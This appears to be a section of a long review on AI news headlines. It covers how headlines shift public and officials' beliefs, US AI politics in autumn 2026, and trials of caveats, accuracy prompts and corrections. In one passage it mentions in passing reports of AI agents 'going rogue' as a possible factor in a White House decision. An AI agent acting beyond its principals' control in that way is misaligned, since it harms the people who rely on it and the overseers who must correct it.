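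*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) used a nationally representative American panel from 2020, which followed the same people over time. The researchers expected people who followed technology news to become more supportive of AI, because 55% of the coverage in that period presented AI as social progress and 33% as a danger that could get out of control. Use of technology news predicted change in support.

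Followers of technology news were also more likely to mention each of these ideas when they described AI in their own words. This fits the view that people draw both hopes and fears from the news. A study that measured only overall support could therefore miss some of what they had picked up.

A panel study rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, because the news use comes before the change in attitude, but something else could still cause both. For example, someone who starts a job at a software company might begin reading technology news in March and become keener on AI by October because of the job. Experiments that randomly assign texts avoid this problem, but they test only a few minutes of reading, while the panel covers months of ordinary news.

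Beliefs can also affect the evidence people get from using AI. *The guarded engagement loop* (Syharat, Zaghi and Motaref, 2026) suggests that people who see AI as risky give it less information and stop after one poor answer, so they get worse results and conclude that it doesn't work well. The researchers did not test this theory, but it is a reason not to assume that using a chatbot will correct a false belief someone got from a headline.

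### Which beliefs researchers can score

A belief about AI capabilities is easy to check if it includes a specific test, setup, score and date. "AI will soon be smarter than people" includes none of these. Predictions about jobs are harder to check because a country can lose jobs for many reasons at once, but people can at least forecast a published figure such as the unemployment rate.

Forecasts of extinction are harder to check, because survival would not show that the worried forecasters were wrong. The most promising approach has been to identify people who forecast short-term questions well and give their views on extinction more weight. But in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

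The forecasting records therefore give little support to either the alarmed or the unconcerned. It may also be too early to expect a link between accuracy and concern, because accuracy on 38 questions, including some about the price of hydrogen, is a rough guide to someone's judgement about AI. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

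## Evidence on policymakers

Headlines could affect AI policy by changing officials' beliefs, even if they changed few voters' minds. No published experiment seems to have shown officials different AI headlines and measured their beliefs afterward. Researchers have instead emailed legislators about AI, surveyed officials at several levels of government, and tested how legislators respond to information on other subjects.

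### Emails to every state legislator

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, promoting an online seminar on AI that December. Each legislator received one of six messages at random. Some messages told a story, for example about competition between the United States and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave neutral facts with a fact sheet. Some of the messages about AI stressed economic and geopolitical effects, and others stressed social and ethical ones. The control message gave only some background on the think tank and a link to its website.

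The researchers recorded whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the seminar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the background message, and facts raised it by about as much. Economic and ethical messages also drew similar engagement, regardless of party.

The 30% is a relative increase, and the researchers' summary doesn't give separate rates for clicks, registrations and attendance. A 30% increase would mean 30 more legislators per thousand if 10% of the control group engaged, but only six more if 2% did.

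Part of the increase may also have occurred because the control message linked to an organisation's website, while the others offered something to read about AI. The comparison between stories and fact sheets is fairer, and neither had a clear advantage.

Schiff and Schiff measured interest rather than persuasion, although they describe the stories as "just as persuasive as expert information". A legislator who already distrusted facial recognition might click on the Williams story and learn nothing new. Another might read the email, become worried and close it, which would count as no engagement. Staff also handle much of a legislator's email, so a click may not have come from the legislator. Publishers' headline tests also measure interest rather than persuasion.

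Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more. This suggests that email outreach mostly reaches the offices already best able to check a claim about AI.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys measure officials' beliefs more directly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

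| Share of officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| Expect AI's overall effect by 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Expect AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation rose by much more than chance would explain. The 2023 sample also had slightly more Republicans, which would tend to lower support, so a change in party mix can't explain the rise.

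Hatz and colleagues found no significant difference between the years in how officials expected AI to affect jobs, surveillance, democracy or anything else they were asked about. Officials seem to have become gloomier about AI in general, and keener on regulating it, without becoming clearly more worried about any particular harm. But the study could have missed smaller changes, because each official answered only some of the questions.

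The headlines that followed ChatGPT's release may have influenced officials' views, but officials could also try the chatbot themselves and see other governments proposing AI laws. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences. They also surveyed different people each year, so they can't tell whether any individual official changed their mind.

The same surveys included a small experiment. Before asking about AI's effects by 2100, the researchers told a random group of officials to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive then. This made answers an estimated 0.12 points more positive on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.27), so the prompt had at most a modest effect. But it contained no information about AI, so the result is weak evidence of how officials would respond to a headline about a new model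 or a new danger.

### Why officials and voters may read a headline differently

Officials and the public may start from different assumptions about how AI affects workers. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local Canadian politicians with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often thought technology complements workers, and they favoured long-term policies. Constituents were more likely to think it replaces workers, and they wanted protection from short-term harm. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for key differences in the groups' make-up.

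A politician and a constituent could therefore read the same headline about an insurer's new chatbot and draw different conclusions about jobs. The survey can't show who would be right, or whether news coverage created the gap. Local experience also seems to matter, since politicians were more sceptical of technology's economic benefits in places highly exposed to earlier automation.

Officials also increasingly learn about issues from AI systems. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* describes a survey by the firm Penta Group of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% of whom said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. This figure doesn't measure what officials believe about AI, but it means some of them may now read a chatbot's summary instead of a headline. The summary could restore a caveat that the headline left out or drop one that the article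 included.

### Agreement on risks, disagreement on remedies

Even if a headline changes an official's view of a risk, the official's party may determine which response they support. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They asked whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern or would not be too hard to address. Among Democrats, 76% called them a major concern, as did 70% of Republicans. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight.

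Only about 2% of the invited legislators took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. The sample included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the true gap in concern could easily be 15 points larger or smaller than the six points reported. The difference over regulation is more trustworthy because it is larger.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how framing worked in real debates. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that such tools could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The supporters then stressed transparency, saying the public should be able to see inside the "black box", and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

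The new argument probably helped, but the bill's sponsor had also dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free from bias. Some legislators may have voted for the weaker bill whatever its supporters said about it, so the case doesn't show how much the framing mattered.

### Do legislators learn as the public does?

Experiments on topics other than AI suggest that legislators respond to new information much as other people do. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) tested what legislators and members of the public knew about how policy proposals would affect government finances. Legislators held inaccurate and biased beliefs, which became more accurate after they received expert research. They largely resembled the public in what they knew, how much they learned and how they used the information.

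By the time legislators voted on bills, however, they seemed to rely on accurate beliefs. The researchers credit the legislative process for this, not superior knowledge or reasoning. If the same is true of AI, survey experiments on the public are a reasonable guide to a legislator's first reaction to a headline, but a poor guide to a vote that follows months of hearings and staff briefings. It may not be, because experts agree much more about what a bill will cost than about the risk of extinction.

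Learning a fact also doesn't necessarily change what a legislator does. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments run in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. Three lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators expert information about bills or budget items. None of the experiments found that this made legislators more likely to support the lobbyists' position in public.

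One experiment also tested whether it mattered who delivered the information. A citizen advocate and a member of the legislature's staff each briefed different legislators in person on bills to help veterans. The advocate had no clear effect. The staff member, using the same information, raised legislators' public support for the bills by about 4 percentage points. Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trusted the non-partisan staff member more. That is plausible, but the experiment involved only one advocate and one staff member, and the staff member may have been better at explaining the bills.

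The other three experiments used emails, and the researchers counted tweets of support. In the last experiment, nobody in either group tweeted. These results are weak evidence about beliefs, because a legislator could have read the email and believed it but seen no reason to post about it. They do suggest that an accurate briefing on AI can fail to change a legislator's public position, and that an official may take a headline more seriously when a trusted aide passes it on.

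### Influence through voters

A headline can also affect officials who never see it. Camp and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Yan in which calls from an interest group's staff did not win state legislators' support for its bill, although there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. AI headlines could work in a similar way:

1. Headlines make some voters more worried about AI, or more determined to have it regulated.
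2. Those voters tell pollsters, contact their representatives or change how they vote.
3. Officials notice and adjust their positions.

The effect can fail at any of these steps. Many worried voters never do anything an official would notice. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, far fewer people signed a petition than said they would.

Officials can also respond to a change in public opinion that hasn't happened. For example, a legislator who saw only the headline "Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity" might back a new law to calm a fear the poll hadn't measured, even if the headline hadn't changed any voter's mind.

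Political parties spend money on their guesses about public opinion. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) describes a $4 million ad campaign against Republicans in four closely contested congressional districts to test whether anxiety about AI would sway voters. Strategists had ambiguous evidence. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in September had given Republicans a small lead on which party voters trusted more to handle AI.

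Politicians can also influence public opinion. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to adopt the views of their own party's politicians on polarised issues. This may be one reason concern about AI ending humanity rose among American liberals between 2023 and 2026 but not among conservatives. Agreement between politicians and their supporters about AI therefore doesn't by itself show who persuaded whom.

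### From "hoax" to task force in autumn 2026

On 14 September 2026, days after Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk made headlines, President Donald Trump called such fears a hoax. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him dismissing the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". On 4 October, he announced a government AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

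It isn't clear that alarming coverage wore down Trump's resistance in under three weeks, because he may not have changed his mind. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force's stated purpose was to keep the United States ahead in "Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI, and to protect Americans' interests. A president who thought extinction was a hoax could want both. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that only five days before the announcement, he had promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

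There are also several explanations for the task force that don't depend on headlines:

- Trump may have been keeping a promise. On 29 September, he and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that he said he would name someone to oversee it in the coming days. Clayton's job was broader, but the timing fits.
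- Events may have worried the White House directly. Companies had reported more cases of AI agents going rogue, and The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026) notes that OpenAI had just postponed its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns.
- Executives may have persuaded him in private. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who had both called for caution, had lunch with him on 29 September. So did Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had played down the danger.
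- Republicans faced midterm elections in November, and Trump was at odds with many of the party's candidates on technology, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026).
- He may have wanted to protect an industry he already favoured. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, links his enthusiasm for AI to the race with China, the building of data centres and a booming stock market.

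The electoral explanation has some problems. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) describes a president holding to positions at odds with voters, including on AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters wanted new AI regulations (quoted in *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, Political Wire, 2026), but it came out three days after Trump announced the task force. He could still have known about similar opinions from earlier or private polls.

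Several of these explanations may involve headlines. For example, voters learned about rogue agents from the news, and public alarm may have made executives more willing to sign the accord. To isolate the effect of the headlines, researchers would need to know what Trump would have done after the same events and meetings if the coverage had been calmer. They have no comparison case, and nobody measured his beliefs before and after.

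The sequence is also consistent with headlines hardening Trump's position before anything softened it, if anything did. Basu reports that warnings about AI had spread across social media the week before Trump's posts, and that Trump's adviser David Sacks and fellow podcast hosts had suggested the backlash was a coordinated "psyop".

A randomised experiment on legislators would provide better evidence. Researchers could email state legislators different headlines about the same AI finding, then ask a few questions with known answers. But if only about 130 replied, as in the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, each of two groups would have about 65 people, and the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more. Most effects in experiments on the public are much smaller.

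## Controlled tests of remedies: better wording, reader training and corrections

Researchers have run controlled trials of wording press office claims more carefully, training readers to judge headlines, and having fact-checkers correct false ones. Most of these trials used health, political or general news. The effects were usually modest, and some remedies made people more doubtful without making them better at telling true headlines from false ones.

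### Changing the press release

Careful wording in press releases can reach the most readers, because one release may lead to dozens of news stories. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. The offices sent their drafts to the researchers just before release. The researchers returned some drafts with suggestions for matching the causal claims to the evidence, some with an added sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect, and some with both. In the rest, they suggested only a harmless synonym swap, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press officers could accept, edit or reject any suggestion.

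The rules for matching claims to evidence could strengthen a claim as well as weaken it. Releases about observational studies had to use words like "may", "might" or "linked to", while releases about experiments could say outright that one thing increases another.

The researchers then coded the 2,257 news stories that followed. Headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the press office had received suggestions about its claims, and 52% of the time when it had not. Nearly all of this gain came from releases that had received both kinds of suggestion, for which 62% of headlines matched the evidence. Suggestions about claims alone brought no improvement, with 49% of headlines matching.

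The trial probably understates the effect of careful wording, because many press offices were already careful. Among published press releases, 76% of headlines matched the evidence where the researchers had offered suggestions, compared with 70% where they had not. Even if every news headline had copied its press release, the gap in the news would have been only about six points. The press offices' caution is consistent with the fall in exaggerated causal claims that Bratton and colleagues reported.

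When Adams and colleagues compared press releases by their actual wording instead of by randomly assigned group, the gap was much larger. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time if the press release headline did, and 32% if it didn't. This comparison is only a correlation, since careful press offices may also deal with more careful reporters.

Caveats carried over from press releases to news stories less often. When a release stated whether the study could show cause and effect, 20% of the resulting stories did too, compared with fewer than 1% when the release did not.

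The trial found no clear sign that caution reduces news coverage, a common worry among press officers. Whether or not the researchers had suggested changes to the claims, 55% of releases led to at least one news story. For the added sentences, the figures were 53% with suggestions and 56% without, a difference that chance could explain. The suggestions required little besides a researcher's time. Press officers accepted only nine of the 22 suggested headline changes (41%), compared with about 60% of the suggested changes to the main claims.

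These rules are easy to apply to an AI headline when the study is observational, as in the earlier example of programmers and AI assistants. The writer changes "AI assistants speed programmers up" to "AI assistants may speed programmers up" and adds a sentence to the text such as "This was an observational study, which does not allow us to conclude that the assistants caused the faster work."

The same rules would leave Berkeley's headline, "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things", almost unchanged, because the study was a randomised experiment and the rules allow strong causal verbs for those. They would even add a sentence explaining that this kind of study is one of the best ways to establish cause and effect. But the headline exaggerated how long the effect lasted and what the researchers had measured. A fairer headline would be "People solve slightly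 fewer problems just after losing AI help".

Adams and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other kinds of caveat, because journalists seemed to respond to how cautious a release sounded rather than to the study's design. They say this still needs confirming. If they are right, a company could put the test setup in its own headline and news coverage might repeat it.

### Whether caveats put readers off

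Writers may leave out caveats because they think readers will ignore them or lose interest. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covers health press releases issued in 2011 by leading British universities and journals. Of the releases that needed a caveat about cause and effect, only 14% had one.

Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested both worries in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*. In the first experiment, 164 people read nine short science stories. Some stories ended with a general caveat that more research was needed. Others added a specific reason, for example that the task in the study was quite simple, and the rest had no caveat.

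On a scale from 0 to 100, the general caveat made the researchers seem about 14 points less confident, and the specific one about 19 points. The caveats changed how interesting people found the story by less than half a point. A separate group didn't find stories with caveats harder to understand. Journalism students in a mock newsroom were as willing to publish press releases with caveats as those without.

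Another experiment used caveats that made no sense. One story reported that testosterone reduced people's ability to read emotions, then gave as a "caveat" that the hormone also increased activity in a part of the brain, which is not a limitation of the study. These caveats still made the researchers seem about six points less confident. The same sentence had no such effect when it began "In an exciting development".

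Bott and colleagues conclude that writers should include a caveat even if most readers won't understand it. That may be good advice for an honest writer, but the result also shows that readers partly respond to the word "caveat" itself, so a company could sound more careful than it had been by admitting a trivial limitation of its model.

The experiments also measured how confident the researchers seemed, which is different from what readers came to believe about testosterone. Every participant had to click through the whole story, including the caveat at the end, which people who see only the headline would miss.

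Caveats may still make people less likely to share a story. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, analysed more than two million Twitter posts about research. Among posts by the same user, those that sounded one standard deviation less certain got about 4% fewer retweets. In an experiment, 292 participants trusted uncertain posts less, were less willing to share them, and expected their followers to find them less interesting.

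However, the experiment compared two extremes. ChatGPT wrote a certain and an uncertain version of each of ten posts, and participants never saw the original wording. One original post said that a probiotic "may increase" the body's absorption of protein. The certain version said a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that the probiotic "significantly enhances" absorption, and the uncertain version said it "might potentially enhance" absorption. The lower trust in the uncertain version was also reasonable, since the certain version claimed far more than the original post.

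The two sets of experiments may not conflict. Bott and colleagues mostly kept the main claim and added a sentence after it, whereas Stavrova and colleagues weakened the claim itself. Stavrova and colleagues also asked about sharing, and people may enjoy reading a cautious story that they wouldn't pass on. For AI news, this suggests stating the finding plainly and then its main limit. Buntz did this in September for GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, with a headline that gave both the model's 62.7% score on the standard setup and its almost perfect score with the adapter.

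### Headlines by language models, and advice for reporters

A newsroom could ask a language model to apply rules like these to every headline. In its posts about probiotics, ChatGPT made the claim stronger or weaker on request, so a model could help tone down overstated headlines, but an editor who asks for "a stronger headline" may also get a stronger claim.

Models can also overstate findings without being asked to. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models turned limited findings into broader ones, even when told to be accurate. A model might turn a result about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general. The odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people.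 Newer models may do better, and the study tested summaries rather than headlines, but headlines leave even less room for a study's limits.

*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* tested how five models wrote about Donald Trump's false claim in 2024 that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. It checked for three failures: repeating the claim without signalling that it was false, omitting it or playing it down, and denying it without giving evidence. A similar test for AI news could give models a company's launch announcement and an independent analysis, ask them for headlines, and count how many repeat the company's figure without indicating how it was obtained.

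In 2022 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a checklist for reporters, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, based on more than 50 news articles. The pitfalls include describing AI as if it acted on its own, illustrating stories with humanoid robots, repeating companies' claims uncritically and leaving out limitations. The list is sensible, but they did not test whether following it leaves readers better informed.

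The 2026 experiment on anthropomorphic language has since tested one item indirectly and found little immediate effect on readers' views. Reporters may have other good reasons to avoid such wording, but editors with limited time would probably do more good by checking for missing limitations.

### Discernment and general distrust

Remedies aimed at readers need a measure that separates better judgement from simple disbelief. The usual one is discernment:

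Discernment = average belief in true items − average belief in false items

Suppose someone sees 20 AI headlines, 15 true and five false. The table shows how likely they think the headlines are to be true, before and after two imaginary remedies. The last column gives the average Brier score, where lower is better.

| | Belief in true headlines | Belief in false headlines | Discernment | Brier score |
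|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 0.11 |
| After a remedy that spreads distrust | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 0.14 |
| After a remedy that improves judgement | 70% | 25% | 45 points | 0.08 |

Both remedies reduced belief in false headlines, so both would look successful in a study that tested only false headlines. But the first remedy reduced belief in true headlines by just as much. It left the reader no better at telling true headlines from false ones, and it made their beliefs less accurate because most of the headlines were true. If 15 of the 20 headlines had been false, the same distrust would have made their beliefs more accurate.

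General distrust is a risk with AI news. Many forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, so someone who learned in 2025 to doubt every impressive AI headline would have missed much of what happened in 2026.

### Training readers to spot clickbait

*Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies* argues that readers' own efforts to correct their mistakes about cause and effect are not enough, and that scientists and the media must help. Training readers is still attractive because it could help them with headlines from outlets that will never change their wording.

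*SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* (Wasike, 2026) tested a short written tutorial with 858 American social media users. The tutorial explained clickbait techniques such as emotionally charged words and forward references, which hint at something in the story without naming it. For example, the "he" in "He loves Beatles, menthol cigs..and longs for muscles like Van Damme" is Kim Jong-un. A control group read about the opening lines of news stories instead. Both groups sorted ten headlines into clickbait and ordinary news before reading, and ten different ones afterwards.

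The average number of correct answers was:

| | Trained group, before | Trained group, after | Control group, before | Control group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait headlines | 3.10 | 3.36 | 3.22 | 3.30 |
| Ordinary headlines | 2.54 | 2.54 | 2.46 | 2.54 |
| All ten headlines | 5.64 | 5.90 | 5.68 | 5.84 |

The trained group got better at recognising clickbait, but not at recognising ordinary news. Overall, its score improved by only 0.1 headlines more than the control group's, or about one extra correct answer per 100 headlines, and chance could explain that difference. Both groups did little better than the five correct answers expected from guessing.

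The training also made people slightly less willing to click on, read or share the headlines. Their willingness fell by 0.14 points on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.04 in the control group. Participants answered these questions about every headline, so some of the fall may have been a loss of interest in ordinary news, although Wasike describes it as a fall in engagement with clickbait. The trained group was more willing than the control group at the start and was still slightly more willing at the end.

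Nobody tested people again later, so it is unclear whether even these small effects last. The tutorial takes only a few minutes, and Wasike suggests that training over several sessions would work better. That may be true, since some longer courses on judging news have made people better at recognising false stories.

People who scored higher on a test of news literacy (knowledge of how news is made and spread) were better at recognising clickbait before any training, and were less inclined to click on the headlines or share them. People who followed the news more closely were more inclined to click and share. These are only correlations, but they suggest that encouraging people to read more news about AI may not make them choosier.

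Much misleading AI news would also pass the tutorial's test. The headline "GPT-6.2 Astra is first AI to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test" names its subject and contains no emotional words. It leaves out the adapter, but readers would have to know about the adapter already to notice, and practice with clickbait won't teach them about it.

### Asking people to think about accuracy

Accuracy prompts are a less demanding remedy. They remind people to consider whether headlines are true, usually by asking them to judge the accuracy of one. They are based on the idea that many people share false news because they aren't thinking about accuracy, rather than because they believe it or don't care whether it's true.

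Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues published the best-known field test in 2021, in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*. They sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links from Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing American sites that fact-checkers rated as untrustworthy. They asked each user to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline. Over the next day, the users shared links from somewhat more trustworthy outlets.

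In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* (2022), Pennycook and Rand combined 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants in total. They found that the prompts reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by about 10%, with little effect on true ones. People therefore became more discerning about what they shared, but the evidence would be stronger if the meta-analysis had come from a group that didn't develop the remedy. The prompts cost almost nothing, so even a small effect could be worthwhile on a large platform.

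These studies measured what people shared, or said they would share, which can improve without any change in what they believe. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, Calvillo and Smelter (2020) studied belief, specifically the illusory truth effect, which is people's tendency to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. This could matter for AI news, where a striking figure such as "95% of AI pilots are failing" may appear in someone's feed dozens of times.

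In their larger experiment, 403 Americans first saw 16 political headlines, half of them false. Some rated how interesting the headlines were, and others rated how truthful they were. After a short questionnaire, everyone judged the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 16 new ones on a scale from 1 to 4.

| What people rated at first | Headlines | Belief in true | Belief in false | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
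| Interest | New | 2.75 | 2.07 | 0.68 |
| | Repeated | 2.90 | 2.28 | 0.62 |
| Truthfulness | New | 2.72 | 2.17 | 0.55 |
| | Repeated | 2.79 | 2.18 | 0.61 |

Repetition made both true and false headlines more believable to people who had first rated how interesting the headlines were. Among people who had first considered whether the headlines were true, the effect was about two-thirds smaller, at 0.13 standard deviations instead of 0.38. But considering truth didn't clearly improve people's judgement of the repeated headlines, because belief in true and false ones was lower by similar amounts. Discernment between true and false headlines was 0.61 in the truthfulness group and 0.62 in the interest group.

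A different comparison is more favourable to the truthfulness group. Repetition raised its discernment by 0.06 points and lowered the interest group's by the same amount. But part of that difference comes from the new headlines, which the interest group was better at judging for no obvious reason. The result was barely statistically significant, and the experiment took place in one sitting.

Thinking about accuracy also helps most when people know something about the subject. Calvillo and Smelter cite earlier experiments in which rating the truth of general statements at first sight removed the effect of repetition only if people knew enough to spot the false ones. Many people don't know enough about AI to do this. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, only 24% knew that language models work by predicting. A prompt to consider accuracy would also help little when two headlines are both true,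 such as those giving GPT-6.2 Astra's score as 100% and 70%.

### Which corrections last

Corrections reach readers after a false headline has already influenced them, and they seldom undo all of that influence (the continued influence effect). Some researchers used to advise against repeating a false claim while correcting it, because they feared this would make the claim more familiar and so more believable.

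Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, found that repeating it can help. Participants rated the accuracy of true and false headlines that looked like social media posts, then saw corrections in one of three formats. For the false headline "Virginia is the No. 1 recipient of federal dollars", these would have been:

- the claim about Virginia again, with a label saying it was false
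- the true version, about California, with a label saying it was true
- the labelled false version followed by the labelled true one

Participants rated the original headlines again straight away. In one experiment, 351 people rated them once more after a week, and in the other, 369 people did so after a month.

Immediately after the corrections, the two formats that repeated the false claim worked equally well, and both worked better than showing only the true version. Belief in the false headlines then rose again in all three groups. Showing both versions worked best after a week and after a month, but its advantage over the other formats was small, about 0.2 standard deviations. In every format, people still believed corrected headlines less than uncorrected ones after a month.

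The advantage may come partly from extra reading time. Each version stayed on screen for eight seconds, so people who saw both had 16 seconds with the correction and everyone else had eight. Wahlheim and colleagues chose this because people in a pilot study got bored when a single headline stayed up for 16 seconds. The choice was reasonable, but it means the experiments can't fully separate the effect of the format from the effect of reading time.

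How well a correction lasts seems to depend largely on whether people remember it. People who were certain that a headline had been corrected continued to disbelieve it. When people had forgotten the correction, their belief often returned to its original level, and in a few cases it ended up higher. There is therefore some basis for the fear that repeating a false claim strengthens belief in it, but belief in the false headline also rose among people who had seen only the true version. Publishers would do better to make corrections memorable than to avoid mentioning the mistake.

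An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy* (Kemp, Loaiza and Wahlheim, 2022), supports this. Participants remembered the true version best if they saw the false one again just before it. Labelling the true version as a correction also helped, but less.

Longer corrections can have large effects on people with no stake in the subject. In *Combatting rumors around the French election* (2023), Fazio, Hong and Pillai showed Americans real fact-checking articles about false rumours from France's 2017 presidential campaign. Average belief in the rumours fell from 4.19 to 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 10. In follow-up experiments, belief was still lower a week later. The articles had much less effect on French readers, who knew more about the candidates and had opinions about them.

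The fact-checkers had phrased their headlines as questions, such as "Was Emmanuel Macron wearing an earpiece during the May 3rd debate?", hoping to arouse curiosity and avoid repeating the rumour as a statement. But the questions worked no better than plain denials. Although belief in the rumour fell, about a third of readers could not say correctly, right after reading, how the article had labelled it.

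A correction also takes more work than a prompt or a tutorial, because someone has to check each claim and then get the correction to people who saw the original. Many misleading AI headlines contain no false statement to label. An editor could still borrow the correction format whose effect lasted best by putting the incomplete claim next to what it leaves out: "GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score came with an adapter; on the standard setup it scored 70%." Another experiment would have to test whether this works as well as correcting a false statement.

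### Remedies tested on AI news

None of the trials of press releases, caveats, clickbait training, accuracy prompts or corrections was about AI news. The experiment on anthropomorphic language and the informal AI Impacts poll on counterarguments come closest, because they tested changes that people often recommend for AI coverage. But neither measured whether readers' beliefs became more accurate.

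Results from health and politics may not apply to AI. Most readers don't yet have the strong loyalties about AI that they have in politics, which could make corrections of AI news more effective. But claims about what AI will do next year often can't be checked in time to correct them, whereas fact-checkers can usually establish whether a politician wore an earpiece. A correction about a model's abilities can also go out of date within months.

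### The objection that hype is about power

Some critics think more accurate headlines would not address the real problem. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argue that hype is harmful because it helps the AI industry gain money and power, spread its products quickly and escape democratic control. They call this entrenchment. They think teaching people to understand AI better is the wrong response, and instead recommend contestation, which means undermining the legitimacy of those who promote hype and organising people to pursue other futures for AI.

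They have a point, because an accurate headline can still serve a company's interests. The news that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% could attract investors and customers even if every reader understood the adapter. Being better informed also doesn't automatically give readers a say in where governments use AI or companies build data centres.

But people who want to challenge an AI system usually need accurate information about it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) finds that institutions often respond to complaints by denying harm or obscuring who is responsible, so campaigners have to document both the harm and who is responsible for it. The paper also partly supports the critics, warning that campaigners who argue only about technical details may be arguing on the institution's terms.

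Better wording can itself be a way to challenge claims about AI. *Research as Resistance* (2025) suggests replacing the vague term "AI" with names for particular systems, which would make it easier to discuss both their flaws and their successes. Residents who read in a headline that a council will use "software that predicts benefit fraud" have more to question than those who read that it will use "AI".

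Accuracy also matters in deciding what to contest. The case for public control is much stronger if AI systems can soon do most office work, or have a real chance of causing a catastrophe, than if they are overrated chatbots. A movement that treats every claim about powerful AI as hype could oppose the wrong things. Chowdhary and colleagues illustrate their tactics with existing campaigns, which can show that a tactic is possible but not how often it works. Campaigners and newsrooms can also pursue both aims at once, since describing the test setup in a headline does not weaken a campaign for stricter laws.

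## Field tests of moderation in online discussion

Many people first see an AI headline as a post on a forum or social network. Moderators, other users and the platform can add a note or comment, change the title, remove replies or move the post down the page. Researchers have tested several of these interventions on live sites, but none of the tests focused on AI news, and most recorded what people did, such as commenting or reposting, rather than what they believed.

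### Fact-checking prompts on r/worldnews

Volunteer moderators run Reddit's communities, which are called subreddits. One of them, r/worldnews, covers news from outside the United States and had more than 14 million subscribers in 2016. Its moderators listed eight news sites that readers often reported for inaccurate or sensational stories. Most were British or Australian tabloids (Nieman Lab, 2017).

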